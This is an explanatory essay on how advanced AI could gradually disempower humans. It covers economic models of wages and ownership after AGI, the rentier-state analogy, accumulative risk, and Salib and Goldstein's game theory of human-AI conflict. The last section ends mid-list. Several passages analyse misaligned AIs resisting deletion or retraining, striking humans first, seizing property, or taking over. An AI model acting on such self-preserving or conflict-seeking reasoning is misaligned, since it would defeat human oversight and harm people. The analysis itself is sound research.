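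In 2022, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got an average of 11.5 percent of their revenue from taxes on companies. In a hypothetical democracy that starts at this average, AI firms grow and wages shrink until company taxes supply 75 percent, about the share that Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

The government's budget choices change first. Suppose $1 billion spent on schools used to raise pupils' lifetime earnings by $5 billion. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the state got back $1.5 billion. If AI has cut the gain in earnings to $500 million, the state gets back only $150 million, and it might earn more by building power stations for data centres. Parents may still want human teachers, but schools no longer pay for themselves. A universal basic income has a similar problem, because the tax to fund it would fall largely on AI companies, and a country that taxed them heavily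 might fall behind one that did not.

Voters would also lose a way of applying pressure, because a general strike would no longer cut off much of the state's income. AI companies could do far more damage by moving abroad, so ministers would have more reason to listen to them.

People in the imagined democracy would still have the vote. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, since people who pay little or no income tax can vote in democracies today. He puts more weight on what people can do to a government that ignores them, such as rebelling or refusing to work. A government that lost an election could stay in office only if officials and soldiers went along with it. Once AI systems did those jobs, it would need far fewer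 people's cooperation. The change in revenue gives the state less reason to listen to voters, and automated policing would make it easier to defy them.

Oil states show how much people's welfare can depend on politics. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each drew slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had autocrats who came to power in the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, find that credible threats of revolt led rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Omanis lived far better under a ruler they could not vote out, a situation close to comfortable marginalisation. But if fear of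 revolt secured their welfare, AI surveillance and armed drones could remove a ruler's reason to provide it.

Norway is the hopeful case. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. A democracy that is healthy when the AI transition begins might therefore keep serving its people. However, Norway is a weaker precedent than it looks. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its army. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives governments a reason to develop their people's skills that AI does not give them.

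### How losses in one system spread to the others

To offset the economic harm, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. If the state protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain more control over what they could read and say. Giving voters more power would help only if AI had not already distorted their beliefs.

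Money also buys influence. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies have a similar reason to resist rules that would reduce their profits, and the more of the economy they control, the more they can spend on resisting them.

Competition between states makes it harder for any one of them to hold back from replacing people with AI. Drago and Laine compare this to ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron let states arm large numbers of ordinary men, after which power spread more widely and inequality fell. AI could reverse this change by making a state's strength depend on machines instead of large numbers of people. A country that kept people in important roles for their own sake might then lose to one that did not.

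These links are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues describe them without measuring them. They explain why losses might spread, but not how fast or whether the losses would stop at a point that people could live with. Their argument is also not a reason to reject redistribution, since people without wages would be worse off without it.

### From marginalisation to death

Kulveit and colleagues argue from history that absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. Past regimes have starved and murdered their own people, but they still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. An economy run by AIs could keep functioning even if people died. People might even have cheap virtual entertainment and pleasant drugs while being unable to afford food.

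Mowshowitz goes further and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long. He expects owners who want to make money to tell their AIs to make as much as possible and then let them act freely, because AIs that wait for human approval will lose. Soon nobody would be in charge, including the AIs, and any AI that set resources aside for humans would lose ground to its rivals. He compares people to monkeys, which survive because many humans want to keep them alive and have the resources to do it. AIs in fierce competition might not have resources to spare for humans.

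How much an AI would lose by being kind depends on how large a share of its income people need. Suppose that two AIs start equal and grow by reinvesting what they earn, but one of them spends a share *c* of its income on keeping humans alive. By the time the selfish AI has grown by a factor of *G*, the size of the kind one relative to it is

G^(1−c) / G = G^(−c).

If *G* is a trillion and *c* is a millionth, the ratio is 0.99997, so the kind AI has lost almost nothing. If *c* is a tenth, the ratio is about 0.06. Competition is therefore most dangerous to people early on, while they still use a large part of the land and energy that AIs can reach. If humans survived that period, supporting them would take too few resources to decide which AI won, unless it also delayed the kind AI for a long time.

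Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when humanity loses any realistic chance of changing course from the moment when people die. Davidad, a researcher Mowshowitz quotes, expected the first within one to five years and the second in 10 to 20, partly because robotics is difficult. In between, people might live comfortably without knowing it was too late. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, estimated in 2024 a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to a process in which the last people died between 2040 and 2050. These are personal judgements, much more definite than anything in Kulveit and colleagues' own argument.

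Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, traces mass unemployment and human extinction to the same cause, more capable agents whose goals differ from ours. An AI that can do everyone's job can probably also invest, negotiate, persuade and plan political campaigns better than people can. Losing jobs alone would be a terrible upheaval but probably would not lead to extinction. Grace expects people to lose their other sources of power at the same time, and sees unemployment as the most visible part of that loss. Either outcome could still happen without the other. AIs that cared about people in the right way could take all the jobs without killing anyone, and an extremely capable AI could exterminate people who were still employed.

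Grace's argument depends on AIs having the wrong goals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues and Mowshowitz think people could lose out even if every AI obeyed its owner. Aligning AIs would therefore resolve much of Grace's worry but leave most of theirs. Grace also explains why people would lose power better than why they would then die, since AIs with different goals could still leave them enough to live on.

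### What would have to fail

The economic condition for survival is simple. Let *Y* be the world's total income, *s* the share that goes to humans, *N* the number of people and *p* the yearly cost of keeping one person alive. Humans as a group can pay for their own survival as long as

sY ≥ Np.

In the earlier example of an economy that grows a hundredfold while the human share falls to 2 percent, average income roughly doubles. If average income started at ten times *p*, the cost of staying alive would have to rise about twentyfold before humans as a group could no longer pay it. But people without property would be in danger much sooner, because they would have nothing to live on once wages and public payments stopped.

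For comfortable marginalisation to become lethal, several protections would have to fail. Owners would have to lose their property, or find that it no longer bought enough to live on. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Most aristocrats lost influence rather than their lives, so the example supports marginalisation better than death. Governments would also have to stop providing for everyone else. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a path from AI replacing workers to people being unable to afford to survive, and concludes that much of the protection must come late on that path, by making sure that people's needs are met. Private help from rich humans, or from AIs with some concern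 for people, would then have to fail too. Finally, people would have to be unable to feed themselves outside the AI economy, because they had lost their land or industry had poisoned it.

The danger depends heavily on whether these failures share a cause. Suppose each of the four protections had a 30 percent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all four happening would be less than 1 percent. If a single loss of power caused all four, it would be 30 percent. Grace's common cause and the spreading losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe both imply that the failures would be linked, which is the best reason to worry about the last step. Even then, extinction would require the failures to happen everywhere and last until nobody was left, so mass death among people without property is considerably easier to imagine.

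### Collapse from many smaller harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual route to catastrophe, *accumulative risk*, in which AI causes many lesser harms that slowly weaken society until a further shock triggers an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises Kasirzadeh's "Perfect Storm" scenario, in which the harms include manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations, none of which need be catastrophic on its own.

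*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the replacement of human workers as one path to this kind of loss of control. Gradual disempowerment could produce an economy that had no use for people but ran smoothly for centuries. Accumulative risk could instead end in a collapse, in which power grids and supply chains would fail and the AIs that relied on them might fail too. Billions of people could die of hunger and disease, but extinction would require something that also killed the survivors. Those survivors might regain control of their own affairs because the AI systems had stopped working.

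### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process, such as organised resistance by people who feel threatened. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI, and others have tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

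Jedlička calls one possible result a *social singularity*, a break in the course of society that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI. It could happen before such AI exists, and could redirect or stop AI development. A warning of disempowerment might therefore help prevent disempowerment if it is widely believed.

These precedents are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had a short-lived direct impact, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may end up stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make suppression easier. Timing would matter a great deal, since strikes work while employers still need the strikers, and revolts are more likely to succeed while people still serve in the army.

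Jedlička's point about uneven adoption is more relevant to survival. The European Union has stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so disempowerment might not be global. A few countries where people kept control could be enough to prevent extinction. But Kulveit and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people, the states with the least human control might end up with the strongest economies. People in the weaker countries would then govern themselves only while the stronger ones left them alone.

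### Whether AIs could protect the people they serve

AIs that do what their users want could warn people that they are losing influence and help them keep it. In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours lists this among the main reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest using AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other AIs. Drago and Laine want developers to align AI with individual users, so that everyone has some control in an AI economy.

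However, a warning may not be enough. 80,000 Hours tells a story in which a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. The directors may understand that they are losing control and still give way, because they have no assurance that other companies will hold back too. AI delegates could help negotiate an agreement to hold back, and they could bargain much faster than people. But a delegate for someone with no money, job or political power would have little to bargain with, however well it argued.

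Mowshowitz thinks that asking an aligned superintelligence how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work, but that it shouldn't be the main plan, because people may take irreversible steps first, such as making very powerful AI available to everyone. He is replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who is less worried. Cowen doubts that AIs in America and China would collude against humans and expects them to check one another's power indefinitely. This is a reasonable answer to fears of a coordinated takeover, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. It can happen because each owner profits from letting an AI act alone, and rival AIs could check one another's power without protecting people.

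### How fast institutions can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. If the same is true elsewhere, ministries and courts will not hand over their work as soon as an AI can do it, and people will have time to notice problems and correct them. This counts against forecasts such as Critch's, in which the whole process takes a couple of decades.

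Slow adoption counts less against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which does not depend on speed. A court that takes 30 years to rely on AI may end up as dependent as one that takes three. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some obstacles to adoption by reforming institutions so that society gets more of the benefits of AI. Some of those reforms could speed up the transfer of decisions to AI unless they gave people new ways to control the results. Their other main proposal, making society more resilient, would help most against accumulative risk, because a resilient society is less likely to collapse after a shock. It would help less against gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no shock and the systems people rely on keep working.

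## What economic models say about human income once AI can do all work

Economists have modelled the wages, property income and transfers that people could live on in an economy run by AI. They often find that wages could stay above today's level for a long time while falling towards zero as a share of all income. People's living standards would then depend mostly on what they owned and whether they could keep it.

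### Work done by people or by compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy that produces output by completing many kinds of work, from growing food to treating patients. Either people or computers can do each kind. Let L(ω) be the human labour that goes into work of type ω, Q(ω) the compute that goes into it, and α(ω) the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. The amount of work done is

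X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω).

The model assumes that AGI exists and that total compute, Q, grows without limit. AGI here means that α(ω) is finite for every kind of work, including physical work that computers do by controlling machines. This makes it possible to automate everything, but not always worthwhile, because compute used for one job is unavailable for another.

*Bottleneck* work is work that the economy cannot keep growing without. For output to grow for ever, either the amount of this work or the value of an extra unit of it must also grow for ever. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. *Supplementary* work is everything else. It may include crafts, hospitality and live performance, which people value, but the economy could keep growing even if their supply stayed fixed.

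All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this model. If only people did some of it, the amount done would stay roughly fixed while compute multiplied everything else. An extra unit of that work would become increasingly valuable, until it was worth using compute to do it, however large α was. Supplementary work may never become that valuable, so people might remain the only ones doing some of it.

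### Why wages stop following output

Today, more machines usually make each worker more productive. After AGI, compute and human skill simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, a person who does one unit of work ω frees α(ω) units of compute for use elsewhere. The economy therefore behaves as if it had Q + H units of compute, where H is the sum of α(ω)L(ω), or all human labour measured in compute. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, so output is proportional to the total:

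Y = A(Q + H).

Here A is the value of the output that one more unit of compute produces. A worker who replaces α units of compute adds Aα to output. In a competitive market that is also the wage:

w = Aα.

An employer asked to pay more would rent compute instead, and one who offered less would lose the worker to a rival. Since Q does not appear in the formula, adding compute raises output but leaves the wage where it was. Workers together earn AH, so the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, is

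AH / A(Q + H) = H / (Q + H).

Suppose human labour is worth 100 units of compute. If the economy also has 100 units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. If compute grows to 9,900 units, workers earn the same amount as before, but their share of all income falls to 1 percent. Supplementary work, which nobody automates, pays less than it would cost to automate. If it paid more, automating it would be profitable.

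Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, and that the long-run limit on computing may be 10⁵⁴. By these estimates, eight billion human brains together perform 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second.

| Total compute (operations a second) | Upper bound on labour share, brain at 10¹⁶ | Upper bound on labour share, brain at 10¹⁸ |
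|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 99.999% | Over 99.999% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.79% | 44% |
| 10⁵⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ % | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ % |

The formula behind the top row holds only once AI does all bottleneck work, so the row is not a forecast. If replacing one person takes 10¹⁶ operations, today's computers, at 10²¹, could replace only 100,000 people. But if compute doubled every year, it would reach 10²⁸ in about 23 years. The uncertainty about how much computation the brain does matters less than it seems to, because a hundredfold difference amounts to less than seven years of growth at that rate.

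### Higher wages and a vanishing share

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, then with constant returns their output would equal 1 percent of total wages before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which is 1 percent of total wages after AGI. A competitive economy already uses its resources efficiently, so the move cannot increase total output, and total wages after AGI must be at least as high as before.

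Suppose wages start at 60 percent of output, then double while output grows a thousandfold. Workers can buy twice as much, but their wages are now only 0.12 percent of output. This would be marginalisation without poverty. Output would hardly fall if people stopped working, which is what the paper's title refers to.

Wages might keep rising if AGI also does scientific research. In a second version of the model, this research produces technology that makes both compute and people more productive, so wages grow, though more slowly than output. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2), wages would grow by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent.

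Models of less extreme automation can also produce rising wages and a falling labour share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower it again while raising average wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace labour. If it lies between 1 and about 3, more AI raises wages and lowers the labour share. Above about 3, more AI lowers both. AGI is by definition a very close substitute for labour, so this model suggests that it could lower wages.

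Average income can also hide large losses for some workers. Restrepo expects a smooth transition if compute is scarce, because firms would automate each task only gradually. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms instead, whole occupations could suddenly lose their value. Workers with the last skills that AI lacked would earn a large premium until AI acquired those skills.

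### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether workers would gain. The paper's proof compares an economy with AGI to one with no automation by compute, but today's economy is already partly automated. Moving from partial to full automation might lower wages, and historically wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They add that the owners of AGI firms could become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work is worth, and people might then need transfers to maintain their welfare.

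They also doubt that compute can replace everything. Sport is valuable partly because a human struggles and wins, and a faster machine would lack that value. Restrepo answers a similar objection about therapists by asking who would insist on a human one if a superhuman team were available at any hour. His answer is persuasive when people mainly want a result, such as a cured child, but much less so when they want a human to do the work.

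Compute may not keep growing quickly. Thompson and colleagues note that yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computers at many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites data showing that the computing power devoted to frontier AI doubles every six months. Slower growth would postpone the fall in the labour share, and would prevent it only if compute stopped growing while people still accounted for a large part of total compute.

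Physical work could also delay the fall in labour's share of income. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, notes that movement and handling objects, which people find easy, take far more computation than logic or mathematics. If machines could never do some essential physical task, the labour share could settle at a positive level, such as one half. But if automating the task just takes a lot of compute, the share still falls to zero. In Bara's example, compute grows by about 22 percent a year, and cognitive work is fully automated after about 12 years and physical work after 92. If compute doubled every year instead, physical work would be fully automated after about 27 years.

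### How land and energy could push wages below subsistence

The proof that wages rise also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land, minerals or energy in limited supply, a zone without AGI would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that people also own the land, so their wages and rents together would still rise, though people who own no land would not receive those rents.

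Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows what scarcity could do. Let output be

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

where L is labour (including AGIs that work like people), K is capital, W is a fixed amount of land, and A is now the level of technology. If labour and capital both grow by a factor m, the wage changes by a factor of m⁻ᶜ. Natural resources receive around 5 percent of world income at present, according to Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. With c = 0.05, a millionfold expansion halves the wage. With c = 0.2, it cuts the wage by 94 percent. Better technology could make up for the first loss by doubling A, and Barnett thinks rapid innovation might keep wages high for years. But technology cannot improve for ever. Growth in productivity of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than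 the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The wage measured in land falls much faster. Dividing the wage, aY/L, by the rent on a unit of land, cY/W, gives

(a/c) × (W/L).

The formula no longer includes technology, so if AGIs multiply the labour force a thousandfold, an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before, however productive everyone has become. A worker could afford plenty of software and gadgets but not a field of wheat, unless new methods could grow food on far less land.

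In the past, wages had a lower limit because when pay fell below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. AGIs would remove that limit, because they could work for the cost of their energy, which may be less than a person needs to live. Korinek says in the lecture *The economics of transformative AI* that for most of history land was scarce and people were disposable, that industrialisation made labour the scarce factor, and that AI may reverse this again. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century.

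He stresses that he is making a claim about wages, not predicting starvation, since people could have other income. In his model, the sum needed to feed everyone may be modest. If this took a third of the world's land, and land earned 5 percent of all income, the rent on that third would be about 1.7 percent of income, no matter how large the economy became. Wages might not cover even this, since the labour share could by then be below 0.8 percent, as in the middle row of the table, but a small tax would. The danger grows if land becomes the main constraint on the economy. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to stay low for a long time, then presumably rise to 100 percent as solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Rent on the same third of the land would then take a third of all income.

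### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists argue that people will always have something to sell, even to AIs that are better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Total output is highest when each producer makes whatever it gives up least to make. Suppose an AI can make 10 meals or 1,000 machine parts in an hour, while a person can make one meal or one part. The AI gives up 100 parts for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person spends an hour making a meal instead of a part, and the AI makes one meal fewer, together they produce the same number of meals and 99 more parts. Both are better off if the AI buys the person's meal for more than one part and fewer than 100.

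The same example shows how little this may be worth. If AIs make some of the meals too, the price of a meal settles at 100 parts, or six minutes of an AI's time, so the person's hourly wage is worth six minutes of AI time, as in Restrepo's formula. Now suppose the person needs a plot of land to produce eight meals a day, and an AI could use the same plot to make goods worth 50 meals. The landowner can charge up to 50 meals in rent, which the person cannot pay. The person goes hungry despite still being relatively better at making meals. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

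The economist Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that a shortage of compute leaves work for people, because AI needs compute and people do not. But he concedes that both need energy, and that AI owners might bid up its price until others could not afford food. Horses lost their place in cities partly because they competed with more profitable uses of land and human effort. Smith expects governments to prevent the same thing happening to people, and when he reposted the essay in 2026, he presented it as an argument for some limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

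Smith also argues that a very rich society would pay people well. If average income reached $10 million a year, customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He believes demand for AI would grow along with its supply, so using AI for such jobs would always mean giving up something more valuable. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the value of a unit of compute settles at A, and nobody pays a hairdresser more than a machine would cost to do the job equally well.

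The argument is stronger for services that people want specifically from other people. If customers always spent 5 percent of their income on these services, the workers who provided them would receive 5 percent of that income, however large it grew. But the customers would probably have to be human, since an AI has no obvious reason to want a human hairdresser. Demand for these services could therefore support people without property only while other people still owned a large part of the economy.

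Comparative advantage also gives no protection against theft or conquest. In the standard example, two countries trade cloth and wine because each gains more than it would alone, and either can refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* changes the example so that one country's dictator conquers the other. The dictator still has a reason to assign work efficiently, but whether the conquered people benefit depends on what the dictator wants. Whether AIs would prefer trade to conquest depends on power and incentives, but the principle assumes from the start that the parties trade.

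### Who would own the compute

If wages shrink to a tiny share of income, almost all income goes to the owners of capital. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that most people would still become much better off as their wages collapsed, because they also have income from investments. It was published on the blog of a company that works on automating jobs. Investments are unevenly distributed, which makes it doubtful that most people would benefit this way.

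The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 percent hold no shares. Housing makes up half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and it is of little use for making robots or running AI. Poor countries would fare worse still. They have been catching up by combining their plentiful labour with imported equipment and know-how, which would no longer work once labour was worth little.

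Even two families that both began with shares could end up with very unequal wealth. If one reinvested enough for its capital to grow by 20 percent a year while the other's grew by 15 percent, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's would increase about 70-fold in a century. A family that spent its capital could not rebuild it by working. At present, when capital grows faster than the workforce, it becomes less productive and wages rise, which restrains inequality. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this restraint.

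Governments could spread either the income from capital or the ownership of it. Growiec and colleagues find that in the long run nearly all income goes to physical capital such as chips and robots, because AI software can be copied on to whatever hardware exists. They therefore favour taxing capital to fund a basic income, or giving everyone a share of the capital, and expect a tax on AI services to become irrelevant. But capital can move abroad to escape tax. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), a country that relies on income from elsewhere also risks gradually losing ownership to foreigners, whom a tax on its own residents' wealth cannot reach.

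The choice between these proposals affects people's power as well as their income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the proposals by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives citizens money but no say in companies except through their votes in elections. A state investment fund lets their government act as a shareholder, and *universal basic capital* gives citizens shares of their own. Citizens would have the most control if each held a switch that could turn off some of the machines, much as workers can strike. Trammell and Ho note that transfers could last without such measures, because rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and it may not need any workers once AI can do all work.

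### Whether human owners would keep their property

In the models so far, people own the compute. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also consider an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on a tax their government collects from it. A high tax gives people more now but slows the growth of the capital that supports them later. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent a year. If the AI's capital could grow by 20 percent a year without the tax, it would grow by about 15 percent a year with it, and so would human consumption. After 50 years, people would consume more than a thousand times as much as at the start.

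This is a very comfortable form of marginalisation, but it depends on a government that can collect taxes from the owner of the entire economy. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the best tax rate and assume that the state can enforce it.

Human owners' share of the economy could also shrink even if they kept all their property. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which people and autonomous AIs both accumulate capital and the AIs respect people's rights. The AIs' part grows faster, so the human share tends towards zero. Inequality among people might even fall. But people and AIs sharing one planet could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and sufficiently capable AIs might then take everything.

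Critics of Trammell and Patel think it naive to expect property rights to last that long. In Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, Yudkowsky compares relying on them to showing the sea a deed written in crayon, and Oliver Habryka says that property has not historically survived changes this large. The objection applies most strongly to the idea that shares bought today could secure a family's future for centuries. It does not show that AIs would seize what people own, which would depend on the AIs' goals and on how much power people still had. If AIs did seize it, no economic law would guarantee people a minimum income. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the AIs would then decide what people received, which could be nothing.

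## What game theory says about peace and trade between humans and AIs

If no economic law would stop AIs from taking what people own, people would keep their property only while AIs gained more by respecting it than by seizing it. Game theory deals with such choices, in which each side's best move depends on what the other side does. Salib and Goldstein argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that present law pushes humans and AIs towards war. They think letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

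Their argument applies to misaligned AIs of moderate power, a wide range of systems that could hope to win a war against humans but might lose it. Humans can switch off weaker AIs. Much stronger ones might have nothing to fear or gain from humans, in which case no law would help.

### Why each side would strike first

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If it pursues a goal the company does not share, it wastes the company's compute, so the company has good reason to delete or retrain it. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goal, so it has a reason to resist. Courts, police and perhaps soldiers would side with the owner, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk worried that an AGI might carry out its task in a harmful way, but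 overlooked the possibility that it would see humans as a threat to its existence.

Salib and Goldstein reduce the conflict to a game between two players, humans and AIs, who each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. A human attack could mean shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

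| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore the humans** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

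Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects Salib and Goldstein's assumptions that victory frees resources for the winner, that fighting destroys some resources, and that it is better to attack than to defend. The last assumption is especially important, because if a surprise attack brought only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it.

Threatening to punish violent AIs would not help, because they already expect their owners to delete them and have nothing more to lose.

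### Why a right not to be harmed would change little

One remedy would be to promise AIs that nobody will delete them or change their goals without good reason, while still allowing companies to make them work all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this as humans giving up 1,500 units to AIs that obey, and the result is a kind of peace. An obedient AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

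This peace depends heavily on the numbers. If humans give up *x*, the AI must end up with more than 1,000 and humans with more than 3,000, so

1,000 < x < 5,000 − 3,000 = 2,000.

If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *x* would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999. Oddly, the arrangement also means that humans would put themselves in danger if they became kinder and stopped exploiting AIs, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking.

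AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise. Humans would lose whatever AIs gained from it, so humans would be tempted to break it. If AIs were growing stronger, humans would be even more tempted, because their chance of winning a war would shrink the longer they waited.

### How small trades could make peace pay

A contract benefits both sides. Without one, a buyer might take the goods without paying, or a seller might take the money and deliver nothing. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5, honest trade gives each side 3, and mutual cheating gives each side 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the trade never happens. A court that makes cheats pay damages removes the gain from cheating, and both sides can then earn 3.

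Humans and AIs could not use a contract to outlaw war, because if one side won, no court would remain to enforce it. But they could make ordinary deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some compute to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes would be small. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. A right to sue for damage would stop people from threatening to destroy the AI to get better terms.

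In Salib and Goldstein's model, a single trade gives each side a payoff of 3, while a successful surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000. But humans and AIs can trade repeatedly, while a war to the finish happens only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. They conclude that lasting trade is worth more to both sides than conquest.

Even then, peace is not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The game has become a *stag hunt*, in which both mutual trade and mutual attack are stable. If trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is less than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 5,100, the chance of attack has to be below about 9 percent. Larger gains from trade therefore reduce the trust that peace requires.

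Salib and Goldstein would grant these rights before AIs become dangerous, to build trust. By giving up the chance to exploit weak AIs, humans would show that they meant to cooperate. One worry is that humans could not withdraw the rights if the plan went wrong. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to override the rights after a serious AI attack. That may reassure humans, but it also gives AIs a reason to doubt that the rights would last.

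Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could expect to stop needing the other, whereas AIs might stop needing humans.

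### How much the future has to matter

An AI that cared little about the future might still prefer to attack now. A standard result about repeated games shows how much weight it must give to the future for peace to last. Suppose two sides play the same game round after round, and a single betrayal ends cooperation for good. The result uses four quantities:

- **T** is the payoff from betraying a partner who cooperates.
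- **R** is each side's payoff from a round in which both cooperate.
- **P** is the payoff from each round after cooperation has ended.
- **d** is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round compared with this one.

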